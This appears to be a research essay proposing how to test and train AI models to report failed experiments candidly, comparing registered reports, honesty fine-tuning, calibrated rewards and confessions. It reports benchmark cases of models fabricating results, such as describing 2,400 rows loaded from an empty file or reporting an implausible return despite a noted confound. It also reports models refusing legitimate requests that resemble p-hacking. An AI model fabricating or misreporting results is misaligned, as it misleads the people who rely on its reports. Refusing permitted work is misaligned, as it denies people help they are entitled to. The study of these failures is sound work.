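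Another item in the same benchmark tests what the model does when a supervisor asks it to change an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.85 in a results file because the hypothesis predicts the higher number. The 20 combinations of model and software passed 72% of the individual checks, but only 40% of the combinations passed every check. The benchmark scores written answers by matching patterns in the text, so some failures may reflect unexpected wording rather than a falsified number.

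*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 18 kinds of misconduct with a legitimate request that looks similar, and scores models on both. On average, 18 model variants scored 86.3 out of 100 on requests for p-hacking and 42.0 on the legitimate counterparts. They had apparently learned to distrust anything that resembled p-hacking. A model trained on many failed hypotheses could easily learn to distrust positive results in the same way.

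Pressure made both kinds of error more common. Messages from a named senior colleague lowered scores on the misconduct tasks from 74.8 to 68.8. Anonymous system notices had little effect on those scores, but lowered scores on the legitimate tasks from 75.3 to 61.4. A test of candor should therefore also measure the success-reporting rate under pressure.

The same study compares how models judge requests with how they act on them, though the "actions" were multiple-choice answers. Models chose better actions after misclassifying a request (85.7) than after classifying it correctly (79.4). Most of this gap probably comes from the mix of tasks. Models found the legitimate requests harder to classify than misconduct (41.6% correct, compared with 71.9%) but easier to act on (89.1, compared with about 72.5). If judging and acting were unrelated within each kind of task, this mix alone would produce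 averages of about 83.7 after a misclassification and 78.6 after a correct classification. The data therefore suggest that recognizing misconduct is a poor predictor of what a model will do next, not that it makes the model behave worse.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests how agents act on 33 tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, for example because a data file contains column headings and no data. Seven models each attempted every task, and human annotators found clear misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest, with one. Given an empty file of sensor readings, it reported loading 2,400 rows and wrote a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist.

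Judgment alone is not enough for candor. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate how much advertising raised a retailer's sales, but the retailer set each month's advertising budget from the previous month's sales. The model noted the problem in a comment in its code, then ignored it and reported a return of about 1,099%.

Yang and colleagues also removed the explicit pressure to finish the task, and undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models made up data just as often but admitted it more, which makes this a useful condition to copy in a test of candor. Admitting failure is always the right answer in this benchmark, so a model that declared every task impossible would get a perfect score. To correct for this, each task needs a matching version with a complete data file.

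### What each result would mean

The table compares the four mixtures, with every change measured against the ordinary one.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The failure-reporting rate rises only with registered reports and null results, and the success-reporting rate holds steady | Text about failed predictions made the model more candid |
| It rises just as much with successful registered reports | The form of a registered report is enough, and the failures add little |
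| It rises just as much with matched standard articles | More research text of any kind helps |
| It rises while the success-reporting rate falls | The model became more pessimistic |
| Neither rate changes, but the model forecasts more failures or writes better registered reports | The model learned how often hypotheses fail, or a style of writing |
| Both rates improve, but not under pressure | The model reports well only when nobody wants good news |
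| The models differ before post-training but not after it | Post-training removed the effect |

Real results will probably be less tidy. Training on registered reports might raise the failure-reporting rate by ten points and lower the success-reporting rate by three. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often experiments fail and how serious each kind of error is. If 40 of 100 experiments fail, the model would report four more failures correctly and about two fewer successes correctly. If only ten fail, it would report one more failure correctly and about three fewer successes.

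If no mixture changes either rate, the registered reports may be useless or the test may be too insensitive to detect their effect. A good registered report includes a check for this problem, and the test could do the same by trying a rival method, such as fine-tuning on candid write-ups. If that method changes the rates and registered reports do not, the test can evidently detect an effect, and the null result is stronger evidence that the registered reports are useless.

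### Rival methods as comparisons

Comparing registered reports with other training methods would also show whether they are worth using. For example, another model could be trained on synthetic documents that explain why an AI system should report its failures, as in model spec midtraining. If both datasets have the same number of tokens, the comparison would show whether direct explanations teach candor better than examples of human scientists at work.

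Fine-tuning on examples is more direct. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues trained dishonest models on conversations in which an assistant admits to harmful instructions or to an earlier lie. Average honesty across five unrelated tests rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the prompt also encouraged honesty. Three of the five models had been trained to lie, so further training of any kind might have undone that training. The team checked this by fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions and web text instead, and honesty training clearly did better.

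All the examples in that dataset are confessions, though. For scientific reporting, about half the examples should describe real successes, and the write-ups should cover different experiments from those in the test.

A reward for calibrated probabilities is another option. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) asks a model for an answer and a confidence q, and rewards it with

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is another proper scoring rule for the confidence, so the model does best to set q to p, its true chance of being right, and then earns p² on average. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, while a hopeless answer given with zero confidence earns nothing. The model therefore can't gain by giving bad answers and admitting that they are bad.

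A test of candor would score the model's statement about whether its experiment supported the hypothesis, and a correct report of a failure would count as much as a correct report of a success. Calibration might carry over to new fields, as it did between areas of biology in Igoe and colleagues' experiments. But a model could give an accurate probability in one line and surround it with prose that makes the result look better than it was, so scorers would still have to read the whole report.

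OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes giving a model a separate reward for a report, called a confession, that it writes after answering. In the confession, the model lists its instructions and states whether it followed each one. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. A registered report is similar because the journal's promise to publish doesn't depend on the result.

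In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to confess 22% of its violations, but if it misbehaved in half, it failed to confess about 9%. The failure-reporting rate would remove this ambiguity. A test should also score the answer and the confession separately, because a good confession doesn't correct the main answer, which users are most likely to read.

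The easiest alternative to training is a report template that requires the original prediction, the outcome of every run, the number of attempts, the rule for choosing which to present, and a verdict of supported, unsupported or inconclusive. *Autonomous Research Agents* proposes a similar checklist. Of the 24 systems the survey reviewed, 67% already disclosed the number of attempts and the selection rule, but only 38% released the random seeds or records that would let someone check. A model can still fill in the template falsely, but it can no longer hide a failed run just by omitting it, and a false count of runs is easy to catch by checking the log.

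Researchers should also combine some of these methods with the registered reports, because documents and examples sometimes work better together. Testing every mixture with and without candid examples in post-training would take eight conditions, or 24 training runs if each is repeated three times. The template needs no training, so researchers could test it first on existing models. If it brought both rates close to 100% even under pressure, registered reports would have little left to improve.
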